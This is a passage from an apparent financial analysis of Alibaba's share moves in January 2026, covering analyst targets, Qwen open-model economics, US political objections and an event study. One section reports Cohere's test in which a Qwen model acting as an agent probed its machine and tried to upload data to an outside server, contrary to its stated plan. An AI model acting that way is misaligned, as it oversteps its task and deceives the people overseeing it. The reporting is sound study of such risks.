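Some of the price-target changes that people connect with January are older. Benzinga's *Breaking Down Alibaba Gr Hldgs*, an automated article of 8 January, lists six analysts' latest targets without dates, but says that only one of the six had published in the previous 30 days. *Alibaba Group*, a web page of broker ratings, shows that JPMorgan, Bernstein, Citi and Barclays changed their targets on 26 November 2025, the day after Alibaba reported its September-quarter results.

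The table combines that page's dates with reasons reported elsewhere. Freedom Capital's old target and reason come from Ghazal Ahmed (2026), *Freedom Capital Downgrades Alibaba (BABA) Despite Raising Price Target to $180*. "Overweight" and "Outperform" mean roughly the same as "Buy".

| Date | Firm | Old target | New target | Rating | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Nov 2025 | JPMorgan | $240 | $230 | Overweight, unchanged | Followed quarterly results |
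| 26 Nov 2025 | Bernstein | $200 | $190 | Outperform, unchanged | Followed quarterly results |
| 26 Nov 2025 | Citi | $218 | $225 | Buy, unchanged | Followed quarterly results |
| 26 Nov 2025 | Barclays | $190 | $195 | Overweight, unchanged | Followed quarterly results |
| 6 Jan 2026 | Freedom Capital | $140 | $180 | Cut from Buy to Hold | Cloud growing, but spending rising fast with uncertain payback |
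| 8 Jan 2026 | Morgan Stanley | $200 | $180 | Overweight, unchanged | Weak shopping and larger "All Others" losses; cloud value unchanged |
| 8 Jan 2026 | Jefferies | $231 | $225 | Buy, unchanged | None for the cut; praised cloud and AI |
| 12 Jan 2026 | Nomura | $215 | $193 | Buy, unchanged | None listed |
| 20–21 Jan 2026 | Arete | $172 | $190 | Raised from Neutral to Buy | None listed |
| 26 Jan 2026 | Nomura | $193 | $237 | Buy, unchanged | None listed |

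By the time Alibaba published its statement on 13 January, analysts had cut three price targets that month and raised one, which came with a downgrade. Barclays had kept its target at $195, and Bernstein kept its own at $190 on 16 January. Analysts mostly kept their Buy ratings and their confidence in the cloud business, so the changes were far from a general re-rating. Jefferies cut its target by less than 3%, and only Morgan Stanley's cut was clearly linked to weak shopping revenue.

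Morgan Stanley's note also shows why optimism about Alibaba's cloud business may not raise an analyst's price target. The bank expected faster cloud growth but kept its value for the business at $84 a share, because it had already assumed most of that growth. A lower value for shopping then reduced the total. The cloud business can outweigh a weak shopping business in an analyst's model only if it does better than the analyst already expects.

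One detail in Morgan Stanley's numbers slightly favours the re-rating story. Yu and colleagues cut their target by 10% but their forecast of earnings per share for the year to March 2028 by 14.5%, so the new target valued each unit of that year's earnings about 5% more highly than before. The multiple rose because their valuation extends many years ahead and they treated part of the weakness as temporary. They did not argue that Alibaba deserved a higher multiple.

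Nomura raised its price target by 23% two weeks after cutting it, which is the strongest sign of a real re-rating in January. Alibaba published no quarterly results in between, so Nomura may well have changed its mind about the value of the AI business, but it could also have raised its profit forecasts. Arete's upgrade is weaker evidence because it restored a Buy rating that the firm had dropped on 9 December and was its fourth rating change in seven months.

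These lists have errors and gaps. Both *Alibaba Group* and Stock Alarm show a firm called Loop Capital setting a $140 target on 6 January. The entry is probably a mistake, because $140 was Freedom's old target and Freedom issued its downgrade that day. *Alibaba Group* omits Goldman's increases from the previous autumn. Zhitong's *Morgan Stanley* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's target was $215 before a cut in March, but neither list includes the date of the earlier cut from $230.

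Still, the average target barely changed. MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Stock Rating Upgraded by Arete* listed it as $192.58 on 21 January, and *Alibaba Group* listed it as $195.17 around the end of the month. Nomura's $44 increase, averaged over 20 analysts, accounts for most of the difference.

Analysts had changed their price targets much more in 2025. Between 21 and 25 February, JPMorgan raised its target from $125 to $170, Morgan Stanley from $100 to $180, and Bernstein from $104 to $165. Morgan Stanley's increase came on the day Alibaba announced the 380 billion yuan plan. On 1 October JPMorgan raised its target from $170 to $245. According to iTiger, the $170 target was based on 12 times expected 2027 earnings. Unless JPMorgan had also raised its earnings forecast, the $245 target implied a multiple of about 17, a true re-rating. Goldman also raised its target that autumn,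 from $179 to $205. Longport reports that Goldman expected customers abroad to supply a quarter of Alibaba Cloud's external revenue by fiscal 2028, and thought Alibaba was following the American cloud companies about two years behind.

### Whether the multiple rose

Investors, as opposed to analysts, started paying more for Alibaba's earnings in January. The shares closed at $146.75 on 7 January, jumped on 12 January, and stood at $169.70 around the end of the month. At the later price, they traded at 23.4 times the past year's earnings, according to *Alibaba Group*. The same earnings, about $7.24 a share, give a ratio of 20.3 at the earlier price.

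This comparison is limited evidence of a re-rating, because past earnings stay fixed until a company reports again. Any price rise between reports therefore looks like a re-rating, even if investors have only raised their profit forecasts. Expected earnings are a better basis. On Morgan Stanley's forecast for the year to March 2027, the shares traded at 22.9 times earnings on 7 January and at about 26.5 times by the end of the month. On the forecast that the bank had just abandoned, the 7 January price was only 19.6 times earnings. Investors may have been more hopeful than Morgan Stanley, but the one detailed set of forecasts from that month fell while the price rose. The market therefore probably did re-rate the shares.

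The shares were rising towards targets that most analysts had set earlier. On 12 January Finviz reported an average target 31.5% above the share price. By the end of the month *Alibaba Group* put the gap at 15%. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of 9 January, Morgan Stanley and Barclays thought the price did not yet fully reflect the cloud business's accelerating growth. Their view implied that the shares deserved a higher valuation, which investors gave them for a few weeks.

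Zhu and colleagues at Bernstein liked the new version of the Qwen app but advised caution because the shares had jumped, leaving their $190 target only 12% above the share price. Bernstein rated Alibaba Outperform, a rating meant for shares it expects to beat the market by more than 15 percentage points within a year. Its own target now made that rating hard to justify.

### Openness as a reason

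Yu and colleagues mention the Qwen app, smart glasses and a change to Alibaba's map service, but they do not list free models among their reasons for liking the shares. According to accounts of the other January notes, Jefferies discussed demand for AI, while Barclays and Goldman discussed the full stack.

Zhu and colleagues cited the 700 million downloads and Airbnb's use of Qwen as evidence that Chinese models were gaining users around the world. They wrote that open release had helped attract this usage "as part of freemium business models", in which a free product leads some users to pay for a better one. This is close to Joe Tsai's account of the strategy. But the argument takes up only a few lines of a long note that is mostly about chatbots and shopping apps, and it did not lead them to raise their price target.

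Their rule of thumb for Alibaba's trading range was "$100-120 for e-commerce plus AI upside", which leaves $50 to $70 of the $169.90 share price for AI. They also wondered what Qwen would be worth as a separate company, since Chinese AI companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax were reaching valuations of $10 billion or more. But $10 billion is only about $4 per Alibaba share. Qwen would need to be worth many times that to explain a large part of the AI upside, so most of it has to come from the cloud and Alibaba's other uses of AI.

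The research firm Morningstar made the most direct link between open models and the value of the shares, and did so before January. Morningstar's *Alibaba Earnings*, written after the September-quarter results, kept its fair value estimate at $258 a share, higher than any of the banks' targets in the table. It cited more than 180,000 derivative models on Hugging Face as outside support for its optimism about Alibaba's AI cloud. The number of derivative models supports a forecast of cloud revenue only if many of the developers, or their employers, rent computing from Alibaba.

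Neither Bernstein nor Morningstar put a separate value on Alibaba's open release of its models. In a valuation model like Morgan Stanley's, a decision to stop publishing the weights would change the price target only if the analysts expected it to keep cloud customers away.

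## The sceptics' case: users who never pay Alibaba, and governments that object

Airbnb, the American home-rental company, uses Qwen in its customer service chatbot and pays Alibaba nothing for it. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company favoured Qwen over ChatGPT for this work because it was "fast and cheap", according to the magazine The Wire China. In May 2026 he said that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Sceptics expect most large foreign users to do the same, using the model but buying computing from another company. They also expect governments to deter some users who might have paid.

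### Where foreign users run Qwen

Two committees of the US House of Representatives asked Airbnb about its use of Qwen in 2026. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the servers belong to a service provider. So Airbnb rents computing for Qwen, as Joe Tsai expects adopters to do, but from a company other than Alibaba.

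Alibaba probably misses out on little revenue. If each exchange and each summary takes 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, Airbnb uses 1.65 billion tokens a day. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* puts Alibaba's price for a mid-sized open Qwen model at $0.43 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, so Alibaba would take in about $260,000 a year for all of Airbnb's work. Even if the guess is ten times too low, the revenue would hardly matter to a company spending 380 billion yuan. The rest of Airbnb's cloud spending would be worth much more, but a free chatbot model was never likely to bring that to Alibaba.

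Meta may have given Alibaba even less. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI, to help train a new model. It is not publicly known where Meta ran Qwen, but the company owns some of the world's largest data centres and had no obvious reason to rent Alibaba's. If the report is right, Alibaba's free release helped a competitor.

Companies other than Alibaba also offer services around Qwen. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a tool for customising open models, including eight from Qwen, according to The Wire China. Such further training is one of the first services an adopter might otherwise buy from Alibaba.

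Alibaba's defenders can answer that foreign users were never its main customers. Foreign cloud companies operate in China only through local partners, and Alibaba has more than a third of the AI cloud market there. A Chinese firm that adopts Qwen is therefore much more likely than Airbnb to rent computing power from Alibaba. This is a good answer, although Chinese rivals can host Qwen too. But it implies that Qwen's popularity abroad, which Alibaba advertises, has little to do with Alibaba's revenue.

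They can also answer that free users may buy later. Singapore's Sea-Lion programme took both the model and the cloud from Alibaba, and small users generally have good reason to rent, because their own machine would stand idle most of the time. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of an Nvidia H200 chip at $1.22 an hour, or about $880 a month, for a very large cloud company that owns it. Token Monopoly's *Best value Qwen3.6 27B API providers* shows Alibaba charging $149 a month for 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens from Qwen3.6-27B, a model that fits on one such chip. A user would need to process about six times as many tokens before a dedicated chip became cheaper, and more at ordinary rental prices.

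Once a small user grows past a certain size, it saves money by leaving Alibaba's metered service and running the weights itself, perhaps on Alibaba's machines but perhaps not. This is a problem for Alibaba because heavy users, who matter most to its revenue, have the most to gain from switching.

Developers may not stay with Qwen out of habit either. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told the House investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and running costs of at least $5,000. Replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but DoorDash said it could drop most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS. If that is typical, developers who learn on Qwen can choose another company for their next model as well as for cloud services.

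### What competing hosts charge

Unlike the maker of a closed model, the maker of an open one cannot set its own price, because it competes with hosts that did not pay to train the model. Suppose a million tokens cost $0.10 to produce and customers would pay $0.50 for them from a closed model, giving Alibaba a profit of $0.40. If Alibaba publishes the weights and rivals sell the same tokens for $0.12, it has to charge about $0.12 too. Its profit falls to about $0.02, so it must sell twenty times as many tokens to earn as much as before.

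Those figures are invented, but real prices cluster as the example suggests. The table gives Token Monopoly's estimates of the monthly cost of running the workload above, 150 million tokens in and 30 million out, on Qwen3.6-27B.

| Host | Monthly cost | Compared with Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Chutes | $105 | 30% less |
| Morph | $115 | 23% less |
| Io Net | $140 | 6% less |
| SiliconFlow | $141 | 5% less |
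| DeepInfra | $144 | 3% less |
| Ambient | $144 | 3% less |
| Venice | $146 | 2% less |
| Alibaba | $149 | – |
| WandB | $198 | 33% more |

Seven of the eight independent hosts undercut Alibaba, five of them by 6% or less. Chutes compresses the model to one byte per parameter instead of two, so its customers may not get quite the same quality. For the newer Qwen3.8-27B, Artificial Analysis found that DeepInfra was only two cents per million tokens cheaper than Alibaba.

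Alibaba could stay ahead if its own machines ran Qwen better than anyone else's. Tsai has said its engineers develop the infrastructure and the model together, but the speed tests show little sign of an advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 397B A17B (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* ranked Alibaba fourth of nine hosts at 88 tokens a second, while the fastest, Clarifai, produced 263. On Qwen3.8-27B, Alibaba was slightly faster than DeepInfra. These tests measure how quickly a host answers one user, not how cheaply it serves many, and Tsai was talking about training. Still, a customer comparing price and speed has little reason to choose Alibaba.

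Alibaba faces the same competition in hosting very large models. Eddie Wu expects most AI to run in the cloud because these models are so big, and he is probably right about the open Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which takes up about 4,800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists Fireworks, DigitalOcean and Modal as hosts alongside Alibaba Cloud, so the cloud business could go to other companies.

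Low prices can still leave a decent margin if the computing costs even less. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model designed to be cheap to run, costs about 1 cent per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 chip, which US export rules make hard for Alibaba to obtain. For the similarly named Qwen3.8-Flash, OpenRouter's *Qwen3.8 Flash* shows customers of the busiest host paying an average of 3.5 cents per million tokens of input, against a list price of 15 cents, because repeated text gets a discount. If the two models cost about the same to run, the 3.5-cent price leaves a decent margin before allowing for idle machines.

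Alibaba faces low prices even in China, where it is strongest. modelcompare.dev's *Qwen3.8 Flash* lists Alibaba's own price as $0.119 per million input tokens in China and $0.150 abroad. Closed models face the same pressure. *Alibaba rebuts PLA report, cuts AI prices, and launches merchant AI tools* reports that Alibaba cut its Chinese price for Qwen3-Max, a closed model, by about half during a price war. This weakens the sceptics' argument considerably, since Alibaba could not count on making anything like the example's $0.40 by closing its models. It would still have to compete with other Chinese models, even without rival hosts.

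### Objections in Washington

In a report published on 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think AI models will be harder to remove, because people adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Anysphere, for example, built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot, which the public learned only after an outside developer identified it.

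According to Bot Mutiny, the chairs want to bar Chinese-developed models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with narrow waivers, from federal systems and contract work. They also propose a programme to build American open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials", which would list a product's models for buyers. None of this is law, and the proposed bans would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its guests.

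Alibaba would lose little directly, because a federal contractor that had to stop running Qwen on its own servers would not have been paying Alibaba anyway. A bill of materials might do more harm, because cautious buyers outside government could then ask their suppliers to remove Qwen. A good American substitute would probably hurt Qwen most, but the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

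The objections apply more strongly to the services that Alibaba charges for. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) told Airbnb in an April letter that a company using a model through a remote interface may be sending sensitive prompts to systems outside its control. Their November report accepts that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China, as IANS notes. Chesky makes the same defence of Airbnb, and it is a sound one. But Alibaba earns nothing from this use of Qwen, which is the one that worries Washington least.

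The chairs have more faith in Alibaba's strategy than the sceptics do. They describe open release as a deliberate way of making the world depend on Chinese technology, and write that "the monetization phase has begun", citing new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But DoorDash's answers suggest that the dependence is still shallow, and new licences do not affect models that companies have already downloaded.

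Some of the security claims about Qwen are also weaker than they sound. The April letter cites research in which politically sensitive terms made certain Chinese models write less secure code. It asserts that Qwen has identical weaknesses because the same censorship rules apply to it. That may be true, but the letter infers this from the rules, not from a test of Qwen. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about the costs, since Airbnb chose Qwen partly for its price.

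A more serious accusation is that Alibaba itself helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The Financial Times reported the allegation in November 2025, citing a White House memo, but could not verify it. Alibaba denied it in a rebuttal carried by a publisher it owns.

Military use of an open model would be much weaker evidence against its maker than proof that the maker had actively helped. The House investigators found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek, and another project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. An army, like Airbnb, can download open weights without help from the company that made them. Proof that Alibaba had actively helped the military would give American companies a strong reason to avoid its cloud, even if they kept using its models.

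### The Cohere test

*Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published by the Canadian AI company Cohere on 26 October 2026, challenged the idea that running a model on one's own servers removes the need to trust its maker. Cohere had tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an agent that could run commands on a computer. By then people had downloaded the model more than three million times from Hugging Face, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

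Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, although it had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's machine had no outside connection.

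This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere repeated the task. Cohere noted that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still produce up to 100 such attempts. In a follow-up test, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of cases, the model targeted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch their access keys. This test pushed the model strongly in that direction, so it gives little indication of how often the model would do so unprompted.

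Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, collected objections from developers. Several thought the model had clumsily tried to test the rule it was meant to write, or had repeated a command from its training. The storage address did not exist when Franzen checked it, though it may have existed earlier. Cohere published no comparable results for other companies' models, so Qwen may be no worse than the rest. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere sells "sovereign AI" to businesses and governments in competition with models like Qwen, which gives it an interest in the result. Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, according to Cornelißen.

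The behaviour seems most likely to be a leftover from training, because a model trained on Alibaba's machines would probably have seen many commands that refer to them. Nobody has shown that Alibaba intended the behaviour or received anyone's data. Whatever the cause, the remedy for a company that uses Qwen is to block every outgoing connection that the task does not need, since the model can reach the internet only if the software around it allows this. A chatbot with no tools cannot upload anything. Users can therefore run Qwen without contact with Alibaba, but doing so takes some care, and a worried government department may find it easier to buy from Cohere.

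### Evidence that would settle the argument

The share of Alibaba Cloud's external revenue from abroad would be a good test of the first argument. The sceptics are right about foreign users if Qwen keeps spreading abroad while that share stays far below the 25% that Goldman Sachs forecast for fiscal 2028. If the share reaches 25% and the new customers are firms that began with free weights, they are wrong. Growth mostly from Chinese companies opening offices abroad would not count against the sceptics.

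Data on who hosts open Qwen models would help too. If Alibaba kept most of the paid traffic on models that others sell for less, customers would evidently be getting something from it besides the weights. In China, the useful comparison is between firms that adopt Qwen and similar firms that adopt DeepSeek. If the Qwen adopters chose Alibaba Cloud much more often, the sceptics' case would be much weaker there.

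The main political question is whether companies not covered by any ban will still drop Qwen or refuse to use Alibaba's cloud outside China. Cohere's finding needs a simpler check, in which someone with no product to sell runs the same task many times, without hints, on Qwen and several American models and counts how often each one tries to contact an outside server.

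## What moved Alibaba's shares in January 2026

Alibaba's shares began to rise before anyone reported the 700 million downloads. They gained 5.3% in New York on Thursday 8 January, lost 2.3% on Friday, and rose sharply on Monday 12 January. Dow Jones Newswires' *Alibaba Up Over 10%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026), a set of market statistics from that July, lists a three-day rise of 13.33%. Given the 7 January close of $146.75, this implies that the shares rose about 10.2% on Monday to close at about $166.30.

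### From Thursday to Monday

Alibaba's shares were down 2.9% at HK$141.6 in Hong Kong on Thursday afternoon, according to the financial news agency ET Net (2026). In New York later that day they rose 5.3%, while the Nasdaq Golden Dragon China Index, which follows Chinese companies listed in the United States, rose only 1.1%. It is hard to say why. The day's best-documented news about Alibaba was that it had told investors it would spend more to become the market leader in food delivery and quick commerce, as Momentum Works' *China's Food Delivery War Meets Its First Serious Regulatory Signal* recounts. Shareholders had little reason to welcome that, because Alibaba was already losing so much money on deliveries.

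On Friday the Chinese government opened an inquiry into those delivery price wars. MLex's *China launches competition investigation, assessment of food-delivery platform services* (2026) reported the announcement at 17:24 Hong Kong time (09:24 GMT), after the market had closed. An antitrust office under the State Council, China's cabinet, said it would inspect the platforms, interview people and send questionnaires. An official quoted in Xinhua's *China launches market competition investigation into food delivery industry* (2026) complained of excessive subsidies that had "squeezed the real economy". Alibaba was one of the main offenders. It had launched a 50 billion yuan subsidy campaign in July 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Tightens Scrutiny of Food Delivery Giants Amid Price Wars* (2026).

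The antitrust inquiry could save the platforms money, although such inquiries are normally bad news for the companies involved and Momentum Works read this one as a formal warning. If Alibaba cut its subsidies alone, it would lose customers to its larger rival Meituan, but if regulators made every platform cut them together, each could spend less without losing much business. Catherine Lim of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the scrutiny would be "supportive of industry margins".

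New York investors did not see it that way at first. They had the news five hours before Friday's session opened, but Alibaba's shares fell 2.3% and the index about 1.3%, according to Longport. AIBase's download estimate came out the same day, but later accounts don't give the hour, so it is unclear whether Friday's fall is also evidence against the downloads as an explanation.

Hong Kong reopened first after the weekend. By 11:55 on Monday (22:55 on Sunday in New York), ET Net reported Alibaba at HK$153.8, up 5% on the day and 4.6% above its last New York price. The Hong Kong and New York prices can't stay far apart for long, because traders would buy the cheaper shares and sell the more expensive ones. If Hong Kong held its gains until the close, nearly half of Monday's rise in New York had happened before anyone there could trade.

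Reports from Hong Kong that morning were mostly about food delivery. In *Meituan, Alibaba shares jump as China seeks to curb price wars*, Yu attributed the gains to the inquiry and added that a report of a forthcoming DeepSeek model had cheered investors in Chinese technology generally. The article doesn't mention Qwen's downloads. The South China Morning Post also reported those on Monday, and some Hong Kong investors may have seen its story before noon, but the downloads were evidently not the main talking point.

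### The explanations on offer

By the time New York closed, news coverage was leading with the downloads. Raghunath (2026), in *Alibaba Stock Climbs 10% As Qwen Downloads Surpass 700 Million*, wrote that the shares surged after the report, and Tenebruso listed the downloads first and the delivery inquiry second. Neither quoted an investor who had bought the shares because of the downloads. The total was not entirely new information, since anyone could have added up Hugging Face's public counts the week before. AIBase's comparison with rival models was probably newer to most readers.

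Asianet Newsable (2026) also listed Nvidia chips, government support for AI in manufacturing and a general rise in Chinese technology shares among the reasons for the move in Alibaba's shares.

The manufacturing plan is the weakest of these explanations. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a policy document from China's industry ministry and seven other government bodies, went online on 7 January. Ma (2026) reported it in *China sets 2027 goal for breakthrough in core AI tech* by 19:26 Beijing time, about three hours before New York opened. Alibaba's shares fell 2.6% that day. The plan was five days old by Monday, though investors may have warmed to it over the weekend.

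The chip story was also a few days old. 3DTested's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims* relays a Bloomberg report that Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 AI chips if Beijing allowed it. More chips would help Alibaba Cloud by giving it more computing capacity to rent out. But on 23 January Bloomberg's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026) described only approval in principle to prepare the purchases. The story may have contributed to Thursday's rise but is less likely to explain Monday's.

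The general rise was large. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the Golden Dragon index was up 4.26% at Monday's close, with Bilibili, a video site, and XPeng, a car maker, both up more than 8%. TMGM's *[Financial Breakfast] China Assets Take Off* (2026), a broker's commentary, gives about 4.5% and calls it the biggest one-day gain in nearly three months. TMGM's explanations include talks between Apple and Google over AI, worries about the independence of America's central bank, and a settlement between China and the EU over electric cars. XPeng's rise could well have come from the car settlement, but hardly from Qwen's downloads.

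### The budget increase that no one else reported

On 14 January Lahiri gave another reason, writing that the shares had climbed about 14% in a week after Alibaba "sharply increased its capital expenditure budget for Alibaba Cloud". The article cited Futunn, a news site run by the online broker Futu. The percentage matches the rise from the close on 7 January to the close on 13 January, but the budget increase is doubtful.

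A day later Ding, in *Alibaba takes major step to link Taobao shopping to main AI app*, still gave Alibaba's pledge as more than $53 billion. Wallstreetcn was still using the 380 billion yuan figure on 22 January. If Alibaba had raised its budget the week before, both would surely have said so. A report of a 480 billion yuan budget came later. Futunn may have reported a forecast of higher spending, such as Morgan Stanley's, as an announcement, or garbled Alibaba's promise to invest more in deliveries. Investors can trade on a false rumour, so the story could still have moved the price a little, but there is no good reason to count it among the causes.

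### Subtracting the market

Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of a piece of news from everything else that moves a share. They first estimate how the share usually moves with the market, using perhaps a year of daily prices from before the news. Then they calculate what it would have done on the day if nothing special had happened to the company, and subtract:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × index return)

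α is the share's usual daily drift, which is close to zero, and β is how far the share tends to move when the index moves by 1%. The simplest version sets α to zero and β to one, so the abnormal return is the share's return minus the index's. The table shows the results of this version for seven trading days in New York.

| Date | Alibaba | Index | Difference, in points | News | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
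| 7 Jan | −2.6% | −1.5% | −1.1 | State plan for AI in manufacturing | Longport |
| 8 Jan | +5.3% | +1.1% | +4.2 | Alibaba to spend more on deliveries | Longport |
| 9 Jan | −2.3% | −1.3% | −1.0 | Delivery inquiry; AIBase estimate | Longport |
| 12 Jan | +10.2% | +4.5% | +5.7 | Wide reporting of the downloads | Dow Jones Newswires, TMGM |
| 14 Jan | +1.9% | −0.2% | +2.1 | None obvious | Longport |
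| 22 Jan | +5% | +1.6% | +3.4 | Report of a chip unit listing | Longport |
| 29 Jan | −0.7% | +0.3% | −1.0 | None obvious | Longport |

On this measure, 5.7 percentage points of Monday's rise were specific to Alibaba and the other 4.5 came from the market. This slightly understates how far Alibaba outperformed the other companies in the index, because its own rise pulled the index up. Assuming Alibaba made up a tenth of the index, the other members rose about 3.9% on average, and Alibaba beat them by 6.3 points.

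The choice of β matters more. On 7 and 9 January, Alibaba fell about 1.75 times as far as the index. Two days are far too few for a proper estimate, but if β were 1.75, a 4.5% rise in the index would have lifted Alibaba by 7.9% without any news, leaving only 2.3 percentage points to explain.

Alibaba also beat the index by 4.2 points on Thursday, before either the download estimate or the inquiry, and for no clear reason. A gap of five or six points is unusual, but it is only slightly larger than Thursday's, so it need not have been caused by a widely reported event.

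### Subtracting the food

Meituan is the best company to compare with Alibaba, because it was affected by the same delivery news but had no Qwen, and deliveries are its main business. Chen (2026), in *China Markets Extended Previous Week's Gains*, reports that Meituan was up 7.2% and Alibaba 5% on Monday in Hong Kong. The Hang Seng Tech Index was up 2.1% at midday, so Meituan beat the index by about 5 percentage points and Alibaba by about 3.

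Meituan rose more than Alibaba that morning, which suggests that the downloads were not driving the market. Delivery is a much smaller part of Alibaba's business than of Meituan's, so the same delivery news should move Alibaba's shares less. Yu reports in *Meituan, Alibaba shares jump as Beijing vows to end price wars* that Meituan rose 14% and Alibaba 4.6% on 25 March, when the authorities again promised to end the price wars. Alibaba's rise that day was about a third of Meituan's. Applying this rough ratio to Meituan's 5-point lead in January, the delivery news would account for 1.7 points of Alibaba's rise, and more than half of its lead over other technology shares in Hong Kong that morning.

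One day in March is weak evidence for the ratio, and JD.com's gains that day make the ratio more doubtful. JD was also in the delivery war, yet it rose just over 2% in Hong Kong and just over 4% in New York, no more than other technology shares. Perhaps investors thought JD, which had entered the business only in February 2025, had less to gain from the war's end. If JD is the only comparison, the delivery news added almost nothing to share prices, and Alibaba's lead of about 6 percentage points in New York must have had other causes.

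The 1.7 points are plausible in dollar terms, though. Google Finance's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd* gives a market value of $394.88 billion at a share price of $165.40, so the company was worth roughly $360 billion at Friday's price of about $151. A 1.7% rise is about $6 billion, slightly less than two quarters of quick-commerce losses at the rate Morgan Stanley expected for December. A rise of that size would make sense if investors believed the inquiry would end the losses about six months sooner.

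After the market and the food, about 4 points of the 10.2 remain.

### The rest of the month

Alibaba published its statement about openness on Tuesday 13 January, and its shares hardly moved. Lahiri gave a premarket price of $173.09 for Wednesday, up 3.64%, which implies that the shares closed on Tuesday at about $167, up 0.4%. Investors already knew that Alibaba released its models, so they learned little from the statement.

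On Thursday the company connected its Qwen app to its shopping, payment, travel and map services. Alibaba (2026) said the app had passed 100 million monthly users, and a vice-president used it on stage to order 40 cups of bubble tea. Alibaba described the upgrade as a way of turning "proprietary model leadership" into applications, two days after calling openness a defining feature of its AI work. The first outside tests were mixed. Saifutdinova reported for the financial site Oninvest that the app could pay for a food delivery but couldn't produce product links for someone who wanted a hiking sweater.

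Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell 2.6% that day, after rising nearly 20% in four sessions. Stephen Leung of the broker UOB Kay Hian attributed the fall to profit-taking rather than a reaction to the app, which seems fair. In New York the shares closed at $170.93 on Thursday and $165.40 on Friday, slightly below their close on the 12th.

A bigger move came on 22 January, when news outlets reported that Alibaba was preparing to list T-Head, its chip design unit, as a separate company. Wallstreetcn's *Another giant after Baidu! Alibaba is reportedly planning to spin off T-head* (2026) says the shares rose as much as 7.4%, to $181.10, and closed up just over 5%. The plan was at an early stage, with no date, and Alibaba did not comment. An AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *Alibaba plans spinoff of chip arm T-Head amid AI boom* (2026) says Alibaba confirmed the plan, but this is poor evidence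 against a report that it declined to do so. Investors had seen other Chinese chip companies soar on their first day of trading, which gave them reason to think T-Head might be worth more on its own.

That gain did not last either. Around the end of the month the shares stood at $169.70, about 2% above their close on 12 January, so they had kept that Monday's rise. If the rise had been only excitement over a headline, one might have expected more of it to fade within three weeks, although it is hard to know what the shares would have done without the T-Head report.

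### What is left for open-source AI

The downloads' effect on Alibaba in particular accounts for at most the remaining 4 points of Monday's rise. Those points also reflect hopes for Nvidia chips, optimism about the cloud, and buyers returning to a share that had fallen more than a fifth from its October high of $192.67. With a β of 1.75 instead of 1, less than one point would remain.

Baidu is another useful comparison because it has an AI business and a cloud, but it doesn't own Qwen and was not a leading competitor in the delivery war. Its shares rose more than 6% in New York on Monday. Alibaba's rose about 4 points more, or a little over 2 points more after subtracting 1.7 for deliveries. The comparison is rough because Baidu had its own news that month, including a planned listing of its chip unit, but it is probably fairer than using an index full of car makers and shopping companies.

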